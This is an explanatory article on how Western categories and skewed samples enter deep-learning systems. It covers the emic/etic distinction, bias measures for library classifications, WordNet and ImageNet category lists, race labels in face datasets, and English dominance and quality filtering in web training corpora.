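# Western cultural bias in deep-learning systems and how to detect the categories built into them

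## What Western bias and built-in categories are

Western cultural bias in deep learning is the tendency of a computer system to work better for, take for granted or favour the things, classifications and values of Europe and the countries settled mainly by Europeans. Deep-learning systems learn a skill, such as recognising objects in photographs or answering questions in writing, from very large numbers of examples instead of from rules that a programmer writes. The examples come from particular places, where people have their own ways of dividing the world into kinds. A system can therefore take over a culture's categories along with its pictures and texts, and the categories are much harder to notice.

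A *training corpus* is the collection of texts, images or recordings from which a system learns. A *label* is a tag on an item in that collection, such as "kitchen" on a photograph. An *annotator* is a person who attaches labels, often for pay and usually from a fixed list. A *taxonomy* is a set of categories arranged in levels, so that "maple" falls under "tree" and "tree" under "plant". The system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple, connected arithmetic units. Training software adjusts the connections, example by example, until the outputs improve. When the network processes a photograph or a sentence, each unit produces a number, its *activation*, which researchers can use to find out what the network has learned.

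Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on sample answers and people's ratings of its own answers, so that it follows instructions and responds in a certain manner. A culture's categories can enter the model through the content of the pretraining text and through the raters' preferences in post-training.

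### Categories with and without a list

A *top-down category* is one that somebody fixes before looking at the data, such as an entry in the list of nouns behind ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A *bottom-up category* is a grouping that emerges when people or models sort or name things without a list. An *implicit category* is one that a system's behaviour depends on even though it isn't on any list.

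Anyone can read and dispute an explicit list of labels. A model trained on raw text has no such list, but it can still inherit categories from the language and habits of its sources. The linguist Kenneth Pike pointed out that a family can say it is having breakfast, and not merely eating together in the morning, only because its culture supplies the category, as Mostowlansky and Rota (2020) recount in *Emic and etic*. Pike also observed that orange juice normally comes before cereal at that meal, an example that Harris (1976) repeats in *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction*. A network trained to predict the next word of American text would pick up such regularities. Words that occur in similar contexts come to produce similar activations, so "cereal", "toast" and "juice" would probably end up close together even though nobody had written down a category of breakfast foods.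 This grouping is learned from the text, but it is still not neutral, and it may work badly for a Korean household that eats rice, soup and side dishes in the morning much as it does in the evening.

### Five things that people call cultural bias

Researchers use the phrase "cultural bias" loosely. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, reviewed 20 papers from 2025 and found that many left the term undefined or gave it their own meaning. In one paper, bias meant that models performed worse on material from sub-Saharan Africa than on Western material. In another, it meant that medical models recommended Western treatments and left out African traditional ones. In a third, on hiring, models gave lower scores to transcripts of Indian job seekers than to those of British ones because of their style of speech, while changing only the names made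 no difference. These are different faults, and a remedy for one may not fix the others. Van de Vijver's *Bias and Equivalence* draws a similar distinction for psychological testing across cultures, separating bias in the theoretical construct, in the method of testing and in the content of individual questions.

A division into five is more useful for machine learning. Suppose a company builds a system to sort photographs of kitchens for a property website. Its staff collect the photographs, draw up a *label set* (the fixed list of answers that annotators or the system may give), and hire annotators to apply it.

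*Sample skew* means that the training data has too few examples from some populations, whatever the categories. If nine in ten photographs come from North America and western Europe, the system will probably make more mistakes on kitchens in Dhaka. Counting the photographs by place reveals the skew but doesn't show whether it causes the mistakes. To test that, the company could add Bangladeshi photographs under the same labels and see whether the mistakes become rarer.

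*Category skew* occurs when the list divides one culture's world finely and another's coarsely or wrongly, and more photographs would not fix it. The company's list might have separate entries for galley, open-plan, farmhouse and eat-in kitchens. Many Malaysian homes have a "wet" kitchen for frying and pounding and a "dry" one for light preparation. On this list, the wet kitchen could only be labelled "other" or be mistaken for a utility room. Showing that the list is at fault takes evidence from outside it, such as people who live with these kitchens sorting the pictures in their own way and consistently making a distinction that the labels don't allow.

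*Skewed application of labels* occurs when annotators apply an adequate list of labels in a biased way. For example, if the list includes "well kept" and "run-down", annotators in Ohio might mark a spotless kitchen with a clay stove as run-down. A researcher can look for this skew by giving the same pictures and list to annotators in several places and checking whether they disagree in a consistent direction. However, the groups may understand "run-down" differently, in which case the problem is partly in the category itself.

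A *default* is what a model assumes when the prompt names no culture. Suppose the company adds a feature that draws kitchens on request. For "a kitchen" it draws an oven, fitted worktops and perhaps an island. For "a kitchen in rural Ghana" it draws something quite different and reasonably accurate, so the system has information about both. A researcher can test for a Western default by comparing the output for the bare request with the outputs for requests that name a range of places. The default is Western if the bare output is consistently closest to the Western ones.

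The company's system might also identify every kitchen correctly and still rank a home with an open-plan kitchen as better for a family, or advise a young couple against sharing a kitchen with the husband's parents. This is a *lean in values*, which accuracy scores cannot reveal. To detect it, a researcher has to ask the model about preferences or right conduct and compare its answers with those of people in different societies, as in a value survey.

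The five overlap, and one can cause or hide another. A shortage of photographs can produce a default, and category skew can hide sample skew, because the company cannot count its pictures of wet kitchens if it has no label for them. None of the five is a fault by definition. Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, argue that some bias is desirable, because a model needs to adopt a culturally situated point of view to answer a particular person well. For example, if a kitchen sorter is for use only in Ohio, the company could reasonably make Ohio kitchens the default.

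### WEIRD subjects and the evidence for culture-bound categories

The worry that one culture's ways of thinking are mistaken for universal human ones is older than current deep-learning systems, and its best-known statement comes from psychology. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) used the acronym WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, to describe the societies from which behavioural scientists draw most of their subjects. They cited Jeffrey Arnett's analysis of papers published in the top journals of six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007. About 68% of the subjects came from the United States, and 96% came from Western industrialised countries, which had 12% of the world's population. Henrich and his colleagues also reviewed experiments that compared populations and concluded that WEIRD subjects are frequently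 outliers.

Several of their cases concern categories. American adults commonly answer "tree" when someone points at a maple and asks what it is. In all the small-scale societies that researchers had studied, people answer at the level of "maple", and children learn names at that level first. American undergraduates consider a robin a typical bird because it shares many features with other birds, while Itza Maya villagers consider the wild turkey typical because of its cultural significance.

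Speakers of different languages also judge direction differently. In one experiment, speakers of Dutch and of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, sat at a table and saw an arrow that pointed, for example, to their right, which was north. They then turned around to a second table with two arrows, one pointing right (now south) and one pointing left (now north), and said which was like the first. Dutch speakers chose the arrow that pointed right, while Tzeltal speakers chose the one that pointed north.

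It is less clear that these differences are specifically Western. Henrich and colleagues attribute the "tree" answer to a lack of contact with the natural world, which would make it an urban category more than a Western one. In a comparison of 20 languages, only English, Dutch and Japanese relied on left-and-right terms as their single preferred system. Henrich and colleagues also list many patterns that people share, such as sorting plants and animals into a hierarchy, and expect that a full accounting would find a large number of such similarities. WEIRD also describes people who took part in experiments, so separate evidence is needed to show whether the texts and photographs in a training corpus have the same slant.

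### Emic, etic and imposed etic

Linguists and anthropologists use the terms *emic* and *etic* to describe whose categories a description uses. Pike coined them in the 1950s from the endings of "phonemic" and "phonetic". Phonetics classifies all the sounds of human speech, while phonemics identifies which differences between sounds matter in a given language. English speakers treat *r* and *l* as different because "rip" and "lip" are different words. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the *r* in "great" quite differently, but it is the same word.

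Pike extended the idea to all behaviour. An etic description starts from categories the researcher devises in advance for use on any culture, while an emic description starts from the distinctions that members of one culture treat as significant. Under the test in Pike's *Language in Relation to a Unified Theory* (1967), two units differ etically when instruments can measure a difference between them, but emically only when people inside the system respond to them differently.

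Harris, an anthropologist, describes how easily an outsider can misinterpret what people do. During fieldwork in a small Brazilian town, he saw children going to school wearing only one shoe. The children and their parents told him that two shoes were better, but siblings were sharing a pair to save money. An outsider could reasonably have guessed that the children preferred to go barefoot.

Pike and Harris disagreed about the status of etic categories. According to Mostowlansky and Rota, Pike saw the categories scholars devise as the emic view of the scholarly community, and as a starting point to be refined until local distinctions replace them. Harris replied that this would end all hope of a science of human social life. He held that etic categories should be judged by what they predict and explain, whether or not the people they describe accept them. He was also astonished that colleagues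 reduced "emic" and "etic" to "culture-specific" and "universal". Cross-cultural psychology nevertheless now uses the terms in a similar way, with emic generally meaning described in a culture's own terms, and etic meaning described in terms meant to apply to all cultures.

The psychologist John Berry took up the distinction in 1969, and the term *imposed etic* comes from his work. It refers to one culture's categories when a researcher applies them to other cultures as if they were universal. A common example is applying the stages of moral development devised by Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, to people everywhere. The imposed categories are usually Western because, as Lancaster University's *Emic-etic distinction* notes, etic research typically emphasises Western-derived models and instruments. Berry still saw a use for borrowed categories. The title of his later paper, *Imposed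 Etics—Emics—Derived Etics*, lists the steps in order: a researcher starts with existing categories, studies each culture in its own terms, and keeps whatever the cultures share as a derived etic. The kitchen company's label set is an imposed etic if the company takes it to Malaysia and skips the middle step, and so is a researcher's checklist for auditing the company if the researcher skips that step.

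### The trouble with "Western" and with countries

The West has no agreed definition. Henrich and colleagues define it as the countries clustered in north-western Europe and British-descent societies such as the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and they admit that the label has important limitations. Yet Arnett's figure of 96%, which they quote, covers North America, Europe, Australia and Israel, and elsewhere in the article they count Russians and Mexicans as non-Western. A finding about "Western" bias can therefore change with the definition, so each study needs to state the one it uses.

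Culture is also hard to define. Plum and colleagues cite a survey of more than 90 papers on culture in language models, none of which explicitly defined the word. The researchers had instead measured stand-ins such as values or demographic groups. Country is a common stand-in because surveys sample by country, and a photograph or web page often shows some sign of where it came from.

It is a poor one, however. Henrich and colleagues report that northern and southern Italians differ in how much weight they give to context when they reason, as do people in Hokkaido and mainland Japan. They also describe a study in which European-American children worked longer at a task when they had made superficial choices about it themselves, while Asian-American children were just as motivated when someone they trusted had chosen for them. Native Americans are among the non-Western populations in several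 of the comparisons, though they live in the country that supplies most of psychology's Western subjects. If a model's answers resemble those of "the United States", they resemble an average that may describe few Americans well.

### The argument and where it can fail

The case that deep-learning systems carry built-in Western categories has four premises:

1. The data from which the systems learn are mostly Western.
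2. Some of the categories in those data are culture-bound.
3. Models learn these categories as defaults.
4. Models apply them to people and things that they do not fit.

Plum and colleagues assert that Western perspectives and English dominate most large training corpora, so a model has far more text about Christmas to learn from than about Diwali. But they warn that language and culture are not interchangeable. A newspaper in Lagos or Mumbai may publish in English without being Western, so a count of English pages could overstate how Western a corpus is.

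Against the second premise, Baumard and Sperber (2010) suggest in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* that some apparently deep differences between cultures come from the experiments. Their example is economic games, in which players divide real money. They argue that people in different places may interpret these games differently without differing in their underlying psychology. The same could be true of people who sort pictures of birds or kitchens.

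An objection to the third premise is that the output may only reflect popularity. A model that draws a fitted kitchen when the request gives no details may be producing the most common kitchen in its data, or the likeliest one given who usually asks in English, without encoding any idea of what a kitchen is. The fourth premise requires someone to decide what fits. Bhandari observes that calling a system biased is a value judgement on which its users may disagree, and if Pike was right about scholars, the person who declares a misfit is also judging by the categories of some community. For example, a Malaysian seller hoping for foreign buyers might well prefer the company's list of kitchens to her own.

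## Category lists in WordNet, ImageNet and library classifications

A list of categories can favour one culture before anyone takes or labels a photograph. One way to check for this is to compare parts of the list and see whether Western and non-Western subjects get the same treatment.

### Three measures of bias in a tree of categories

Warburton, Kemp and colleagues (2024) devised three such measures for taxonomies in *Quantifying Bias in Hierarchical Category Systems*. They begin by tagging the categories, working down each branch from the top until they reach one that is clearly Western or clearly non-Western. Everything beneath this *starting category* inherits its tag. Categories that mix the two stay untagged.

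*Count bias* means more categories have one tag than the other. *Level bias* means the starting categories with one tag are nearer the top of the tree, where they seem more general or important. *Descendant bias* means the starting categories with one tag have more subcategories beneath them on average, so the list divides their subject more finely.

Suppose a record shop sorts its stock under three headings: Classical, Country and World Music. World Music contains Celtic, Gamelan and Indian Classical, so it mixes Western and non-Western music and stays untagged. The tree then has five starting categories:

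| Starting category | Tag | Level | Subcategories beneath it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Western | 1 | 4 (opera, symphony, chamber music and, under chamber music, string quartet) |
| Country | Western | 1 | 2 (bluegrass, honky-tonk) |
| Celtic | Western | 2 | 0 |
| Gamelan | non-Western | 2 | 0 |
| Indian Classical | non-Western | 2 | 1 (Carnatic) |

Count bias compares the total number of starting categories and subcategories in each group. There are 3 + 6 = 9 Western categories and 2 + 1 = 3 non-Western ones, so 75% of the tagged categories are Western. Level bias compares the average level of the starting categories, which is (1 + 1 + 2) / 3 = 1.33 for Western ones and (2 + 2) / 2 = 2 for non-Western ones, so the non-Western ones are lower down on average. Descendant bias compares the average number of subcategories per starting category, which is (4 + 2 + 0) / 3 = 2 for Western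 ones and (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 for non-Western ones.

The measures can give conflicting results. If the shop added six kinds of gamelan, Western and non-Western music would each have a count of nine, and the average number of subcategories would be higher for non-Western music, at 3.5 compared with 2. But a customer would still have to go through World Music to find any non-Western music.

Category names can also reflect bias, which none of the three measures captures. The shop uses "Classical" alone for the European tradition but adds an adjective for the Indian one. Warburton and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same pattern in the Library of Congress Classification, where "God" on its own refers only to the Christian God.

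### Western bias in two library systems

Warburton and colleagues applied the measures to the two systems most American libraries use to shelve books. The Library of Congress Classification has 21 main classes and no limit on how many parts a category can have. The Dewey Decimal Classification has ten main classes and divides each category into at most ten parts, which makes it deeper. The researchers looked at religion, history, and language and literature because category names in those subjects usually show which part of the world they concern.

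They define the West culturally, as 68 countries, or about 35% of the world's total, so their definition is much wider than that of Henrich and colleagues. They tagged Indigenous languages of the Americas and Oceania as non-Western. They generally tagged Abrahamic religions as Western but tagged Islam as non-Western, reasoning that tagging it as Western would probably only increase any Western bias they found.

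Both systems showed count bias. In the Library of Congress system, 62% of the 2,598 tagged categories were Western, and in Dewey, 69% of 12,372 were. The researchers compared these figures with random tagging of every category and found a statistically significant difference for all subjects. The test assumes that the categories are independent, but they inherited their tags from only 62 starting categories in one system and 99 in the other, so the bias is less certain than the test suggests.

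Level bias depended on the subject. Western starting categories were significantly higher up for language and literature in both systems, and for religion in Dewey only. For history, neither system had a significant difference, and in Dewey the Western categories actually started slightly lower. Descendant bias appeared only in Dewey:

| Average subcategories per starting category | Library of Congress, Western | Library of Congress, non-Western | Dewey, Western | Dewey, non-Western |
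|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 44.5 | 23.3 | 196.7 | 22.5 |
| Language and literature | 29.2 | 27.9 | 183.7 | 82.2 |
| History | 53.2 | 54.1 | 231.0 | 51.9 |

None of the Library of Congress differences was significant, but in Dewey the differences for religion and for language and literature were significant. The difference for history was the largest in absolute terms, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62), because there are only 18 starting categories and one of them, on North America, has far more subcategories than the rest.

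Western subjects may have more categories because libraries hold more books on them. Librarians design a classification to fit the literature it has to organise, a principle they call *literary warrant*, so a library with many books on Christianity needs many categories for them. Warburton and colleagues examined this explanation using the records of 3.32 million books in Ohio's academic libraries. In Dewey's religion class, they report, the average Western category holds 0.17% of the books and the average non-Western one 1.10%. They conclude that the number of books cannot fully explain the number of categories, because non-Western categories are more crowded. They found no such gap for language and literature in Dewey or for history in the Library of Congress system.

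These percentages support the reply less well than they seem to. In the article's figures for starting categories, the average share of books is always 100% divided by the number of categories, which gives 11.1% for Dewey's nine Western categories on religion and 9.1% for the eleven non-Western ones. This happens if the shares are calculated separately for Western and non-Western books, so that each set adds up to 100%. The figures for all categories appear to work the same way. If so, any group with many categories has a low average share, however many books it has. Answering the objection would require the raw numbers of books, and the article reports only that the libraries held more Western books than non-Western ones.

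In religion, Dewey has almost nine times as many subcategories for a Western starting category as for a non-Western one, while the Library of Congress system has about twice as many. Both systems were applied to the same books, so the books alone can't explain the difference. Some of it may come from how the researchers reconstructed the category trees, because they used published outlines for the Library of Congress system and, for Dewey's lower levels, a table from the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing.

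Demand for the average book doesn't explain the finer Western categories in religion, contrary to a second version of the objection, that readers want Western books more. Among the religion books available for borrowing in 2007, readers took out 44% of the non-Western ones and 28% of the Western ones. For language and literature in Dewey, they took out 18% of the non-Western books and 23% of the Western ones, and for history the rates were similar. A larger Western collection could still attract more borrowing overall.

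All of this assumes that a fair list would have as many Western categories as non-Western ones. Warburton and colleagues chose an even split for simplicity and consider it cautious, since Africa and Asia had 75% of the world's population in 2022. A librarian in Ohio might prefer a split based on what local readers use. The measures show how a list distributes its detail, but people still have to decide which distribution would be fair.

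### From WordNet to ImageNet

Computer vision's best-known category list comes from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that researchers at Princeton University began in the 1980s. WordNet groups English words into sets of synonyms called *synsets*, each standing for one concept. "Auto" and "car" belong to one synset, while "crane" has one for the bird and another for the machine. The noun synsets form a taxonomic tree.

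English naturally has more words for things its speakers often talk about. Warburton and colleagues looked for this pattern in WordNet by comparing domestic with wild mammals. They found 19 domestic species and 309 wild ones, but when they included subcategories such as breeds, they counted 398 domestic categories and 344 wild ones. A domestic species had 20 subcategories on average and a wild one 0.13, while their levels in the hierarchy hardly differed. WordNet therefore gives more detail to animals that people keep, but this doesn't measure Western bias, since people all over the world keep animals. The researchers think ImageNet probably inherited Western biases from WordNet, but they did not test this.

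ImageNet's creators set out to illustrate WordNet's nouns with photographs. By the count of Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the full collection contains 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets. The team built it in three steps:

1. They took the concepts from WordNet, together with its tree.
2. They searched the web for each concept. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition based on the collection, describes how they entered the English synonyms into several search engines and added words from the level above, as in "whippet dog". They also translated the searches into languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.
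3. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the results. A worker saw one concept, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a set of pictures, and clicked on those that contained it.

The translated searches could bring in pictures from more places but couldn't add concepts, because even a search in Chinese was for something already in the English list. The workers couldn't change the list either. As *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) points out, they only had to confirm whether the given label applied, and nobody showed them similar labels to choose from. The data therefore don't record whether a worker would have called the object something else.

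Most research has used a much smaller list called ImageNet-1k, the 1,000 classes of the annual competition. For the first competition, in 2010, the organisers picked synsets at random and removed those that seemed too obscure. In 2011 they changed 321 of the classes, partly because the new task was to mark where an object was in the picture, which is hard for a class like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds to test whether systems could make fine distinctions. The list has not changed since then and includes 120 dog breeds.

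These decisions had different motives. The dog breeds served a technical purpose, and another finely divided group might have done just as well. But whether a category is "too obscure" depends on who is judging, and a random draw from WordNet can only return categories that English speakers put there. In either case, the resulting list suits some people's knowledge better than others'.

### What biologists found in the wildlife classes

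Wild animals make a good test of the list because biologists independently record which species exist and where they live. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 experts to examine the 269 classes of wild animals in ImageNet-1k and the 13,450 pictures of them in its validation set, which researchers use to check a trained system.

The choice of classes was heavily skewed towards the United States and Europe. Of the 25 bird classes that name a single species, 60% are for birds found in the United States and 48% for birds found in Europe, compared with 8.4% and 5.0% of the world's bird species. Of about sixty eagle species, only the bald eagle, the American national bird, has its own class. The list also has 93 classes of mammals and 27 of insects, although biologists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. The only insect species with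 its own class is the monarch butterfly, probably the most familiar butterfly in the United States.

Other classes are broad enough to include the whole world, but their pictures don't represent it evenly. All the pictures in the "jay" class show jays, but 62% show the blue jay, a North American bird and one of 49 species. This is sample skew, whereas the lack of classes for other eagles is category skew.

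The two faults can also combine. One class refers to the European goldfinch, *Carduelis carduelis*, which lives in Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its pictures are wrong. Most of the wrong pictures show the American goldfinch, because a search for the English word "goldfinch" mostly found that bird.

Of the wildlife pictures, 12.3% had the wrong label. The competition's organisers had checked 1,500 test pictures of all kinds and found only five errors. The samples differ, but part of the gap is probably due to who did the checking. Members of the public who mistake herons for cranes will approve the wrong pictures, even when they check each other's work. However, many of the errors have nothing to do with culture. The "kit fox" class refers to one species, but 92% of its pictures are wrong because people also call any young fox a kit.

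The comparison with the world's species is open to question too. A list in proportion to biodiversity would consist largely of insects that few people could recognise, so it would be of little use for sorting personal photographs. Luccioni and Rolnick argue that the classes don't reflect the animals people most often see either, but they give no figures for that. They also judge the classes by a scientific standard. They object to the class "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, because it overlaps with "African elephant" and is a human category rather than a biological one. A ranger who protects elephants from ivory poachers might find "tusker" more useful than "African elephant". When asked about the "cricket" class, one of their own experts noted that katydids are not crickets in his classification but that people in Britain call them bush-crickets.

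### Categories for people

The full ImageNet also sorted people. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) found that the categories under "person" included occupations such as "hairdresser", nationalities and ethnic groups, and judgements such as "bad person", "failure" and "kleptomaniac". A photograph of a woman asleep on an aeroplane was labelled "snob". To show what a system would learn from such data, Crawford and Paglen trained one on the person categories alone and let the public upload pictures of themselves for it to classify.

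They also argue that a data set of this kind rests on the assumption that each concept is fixed and universal and that its members have something visible in common. ImageNet, for example, had separate classes for assistant and associate professors, although nothing visible distinguishes the two ranks. Removing the insulting labels leaves that assumption in place, and they argue that there is no neutral standpoint from which to compile a better list.

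It is harder to say how far this is evidence of Western bias. Some categories plainly reflect American distinctions, such as "Texan", "German American" and "Mexican-American", which Crawford and Paglen mention alongside "Nigerian" and "Pakistani". But they picked striking examples and didn't measure how finely the list divides different parts of the world. The measures of count, level and descendant bias would suit that task well.

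Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, traced the same vocabulary into other collections, a pattern they call the "WordNet effect". Tiny Images, a set of 79 million small pictures, also took its labels from WordNet, including racial slurs. Its curators withdrew it after press coverage of the paper. ML-Images, from the Chinese company Tencent, still contained at least 315 of the categories that ImageNet's team had by then rejected. A data set made in China can thus carry the categories of an American list of English words, which is a reason not to judge a system's cultural slant by where its developer is based.

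ImageNet's team had begun its review before the criticism became widely known. According to the ImageNet website, the team disabled downloads of the full data in January 2019, leaving only the competition's 1,000 classes available. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had helped create ImageNet, then reviewed its 2,832 person categories in two rounds. First, 12 graduate students from four countries marked 1,593 labels as unsafe because they were offensive in themselves or, like labels for religion or sexual orientation, could offend when applied to a stranger. Next, online workers rated how easily each of the other 1,239 brought an image to mind, from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"), and only 158 scored 4 or more. The researchers also proposed a tool for rebalancing the pictures in a category by gender, skin colour and age.

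The second round had a cultural bias of its own. Workers gave low scores to words they didn't know, such as "peasant" (3.36) and "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands (1.70). Such a filter favours words the raters know, so it would probably also give low scores to Japanese or Nigerian occupations. "Bridegroom" got a perfect 5.0, although Yang and colleagues describe the imagery it evokes as highly culturally biased. People can easily picture a bridegroom, but with the clothes and ceremony of their own society.

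ImageNet has since removed 2,702 person categories from the full collection, but the 1,000 competition classes are unchanged. Three of these are for people: bridegroom, scuba diver and baseball player. Many pictures in other classes also show people, though the labels don't mention them. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues found at least one face in 17% of all the competition's pictures and made a version with blurred faces to protect privacy.

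Crawford and Paglen, in comments to The Art Newspaper (2019), welcomed the clean-up as a first step but questioned how far a technical correction could resolve the deeper problems. Their doubt seems justified for category skew, at least, because the clean-up removed bad labels and proposed a better balance of pictures but added no categories that WordNet lacked.

### The same race labels with different meanings

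Race labels on photographs of faces are a harder case, because researchers often add them to make systems fairer. To test whether a face-recognition system makes more mistakes with one group than another, they need to assign people to groups. Many of these data sets use four categories: White, Black, East Asian and South Asian. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, note that the scheme draws partly on the categories of the US census. It has no category for Indigenous Americans and no clear one for people from the Middle East or North Africa.

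Racial classifications vary between countries and periods, so the same person could have had a different race in apartheid South Africa than in the United States. Crawford and Paglen contrast the South African system, in which officials sorted people into four groups by appearance and reputation and often reclassified them, with the American "one-drop" rule, under which a single African ancestor made a person Black.

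Khan and Fu tested whether the four labels mean the same thing in different data sets. They trained a separate classifier on each of four data sets, so that it learned how that set's annotators assigned race. Each classifier was between 81% and 93% accurate on faces from its own data set, but averaged only between 72% and 81% on the others. The data sets therefore share a core of rules for assigning race but differ in how they label many people.

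To check whether the classifiers disagreed only because each had seen too few kinds of face, the researchers split each data set into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. For three of the four data sets, classifiers trained on the same set still agreed with one another more than classifiers trained on different sets did. This suggests that the data sets follow different rules for assigning race, though the gain in agreement was small, between 3% and 9%.

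Agreement also varied by category. The researchers measured it with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa averaged 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for East Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White, so the scheme does not define Western faces most clearly.

Khan and Fu last collected photographs of eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Korean faces (0.96) and Icelandic ones (0.94), but much less on Filipino (0.47) and Sardinian ones (0.49). Gambian faces scored 0.89 and Ethiopian ones 0.58. The lowest score, 0.35, was for the Baloch, who live in western South Asia. Khan and Fu conclude that the data sets encode stereotypes, and that the "Black" category looks consistent because the sets include only a narrow range of Black people.

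The samples were small, with 27 to 49 faces per group, and another possible explanation is that Baloch or Sardinian faces lie near the borders between categories, where any classifier would be less certain. But that would also count against using the four categories to test for fairness. A company could find that its system works equally well for "South Asians" and never learn that it often fails for the Baloch, because its test has no category for them.

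### Where the lists remain after training on captions

Many vision models in 2025 and 2026 learn from photographs and the captions or other text that people posted with them, so their training needs no list of classes. Such a model can learn any category that appears often enough in the text, including ones that WordNet lacks. People still use lists of classes when they apply and test the model.

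To sort pictures with a caption-trained model, a developer usually lists possible labels, and the software chooses the one whose wording best matches each picture. If the list has no entry for wet kitchens, the software will mislabel them, even if the model learned about them from its captions. The category skew is then in the developer's list, not the model, and is easy to correct once someone notices it.

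Tests are slower to change, and researchers still use ImageNet's 1,000 classes to compare new vision models, including models that never trained on them. The test measures whether a model can tell apart 120 breeds of dog, but not whether it can tell apart the eagles of Africa and Asia. Luccioni and Rolnick add that researchers without the computing power to train a model from scratch often start from a network already trained on ImageNet. Khan and Fu did this in their study of racial categories.

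WordNet can shape research on cultural differences. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) compares what speakers of different languages mention when they describe the same pictures. The researchers translated the captions into English, matched the nouns to WordNet synsets, and kept those that occurred often enough, along with the categories that link them in WordNet's tree, for a total of 649 categories. This method can show that speakers of one language mention animals or furniture more often than speakers of another. It is much less able to show that the two groups classify these things differently, because a distinction without an English counterpart may disappear in translation or matching. Researchers can instead ask native speakers to choose the concepts before collecting the pictures.

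## Skewed samples of photographs and text

Even if a list of categories suited everyone, a system could still learn those categories mostly from Western examples. A training corpus is built in stages. People put texts and pictures online, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages automatically) copies some of them, filters discard much of what it copied, and developers decide how often the model sees the rest. The share of non-Western material can shrink at every stage without anyone selecting by country, because the rules usually concern language or quality.

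### English on the web

W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* shows English falling from 63.6% in January 2022 to 49.3% in January 2025. German fell from 6.0% in 2019 to 2.0% in 2022, then rose to 5.6% in 2025. Some of this swing probably comes from the way websites were counted, since most German websites are unlikely to have disappeared and then returned.

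The survey also counts a one-page site the same as a newspaper's archive. Estimates of the English share of web pages are disputed. In *A Meta Conversation with AI*, Pimienta (2026) asked 11 AI applications about this share and discussed with one of them why such systems favour a heavily promoted source over sounder but less visible research.

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation's free archive of web pages, instead of crawling the web themselves. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* lists 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, although the speaker count in its title is based on estimates for only seven of them. Common Crawl acknowledges that English is overrepresented, and in late 2024 it began asking speakers of other languages to suggest websites. Vaughan, an engineer at the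 foundation, later reported that 67 people had contributed and that the crawler's starting list had grown by more than 4,700 addresses. That is very few compared with the billions of pages in the archive, though each address can lead the crawler to others.

### Filters for language and quality

Raw web text is full of spam, menus and privacy notices, so developers filter it. *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that FineWeb, a large English corpus made from Common Crawl, keeps only pages that a language detector gives a score of at least 0.65 for English. A stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, keeps the pages with the highest scores for educational value, which leaves 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier that assigns these scores was trained on ratings from Meta's language model Llama 3, so one model's ratings influence which text later models are trained on.

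English can outweigh other languages in training data even when filtering doesn't favor it. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, used a looser version of FineWeb-Edu that keeps about 36% of the English tokens, and about a third of the documents in collections for other languages. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) reports that this still left about 35% more web text in English than in all other languages combined. Since the cuts were similar, most of the imbalance seems to have existed before filtering.

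A filtering rule that works for English can also discard good pages in other languages. Some filters remove a page if too many of its lines lack final punctuation, but Thai writers don't normally end sentences with a full stop. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the FineWeb method to other languages, therefore examines ways to adapt such limits to each language, including limits on word length.

Quality is harder to adjust for because somebody has to supply examples of it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for its 2020 language model, GPT-3. They trained a classifier to distinguish a random sample of Common Crawl from three sources that developers treat as good: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The classifier gives a new page a higher score the more it resembles these sources.

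Those sources lean towards the English-speaking West. The ten most common websites in the Reddit-linked collection are all British, American or Canadian, with the BBC and The Guardian at the top. Seven of the ten people mentioned most in English Wikipedia are presidents of the United States.

The researchers ran the filter on 910,000 articles from newspapers at 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Among opinion pieces, one entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and those using "I" or "you" scored about 5 points lower. The scores didn't match other measures of quality, such as the factual reliability of news sources or literary prizes. Since every school was in the United States, this is evidence about class and place within one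 Western country, and it doesn't show how the filter scores newspapers from elsewhere, such as Lagos.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used the place names on those pages to assign 6.5 million of the sites to a country, and ran ten common filters on another page from each site. The language detector CLD2 was the most uneven across regions. Filtering out the pages it scored lowest, about 5% of the total, removed pages from East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from northern Europe.

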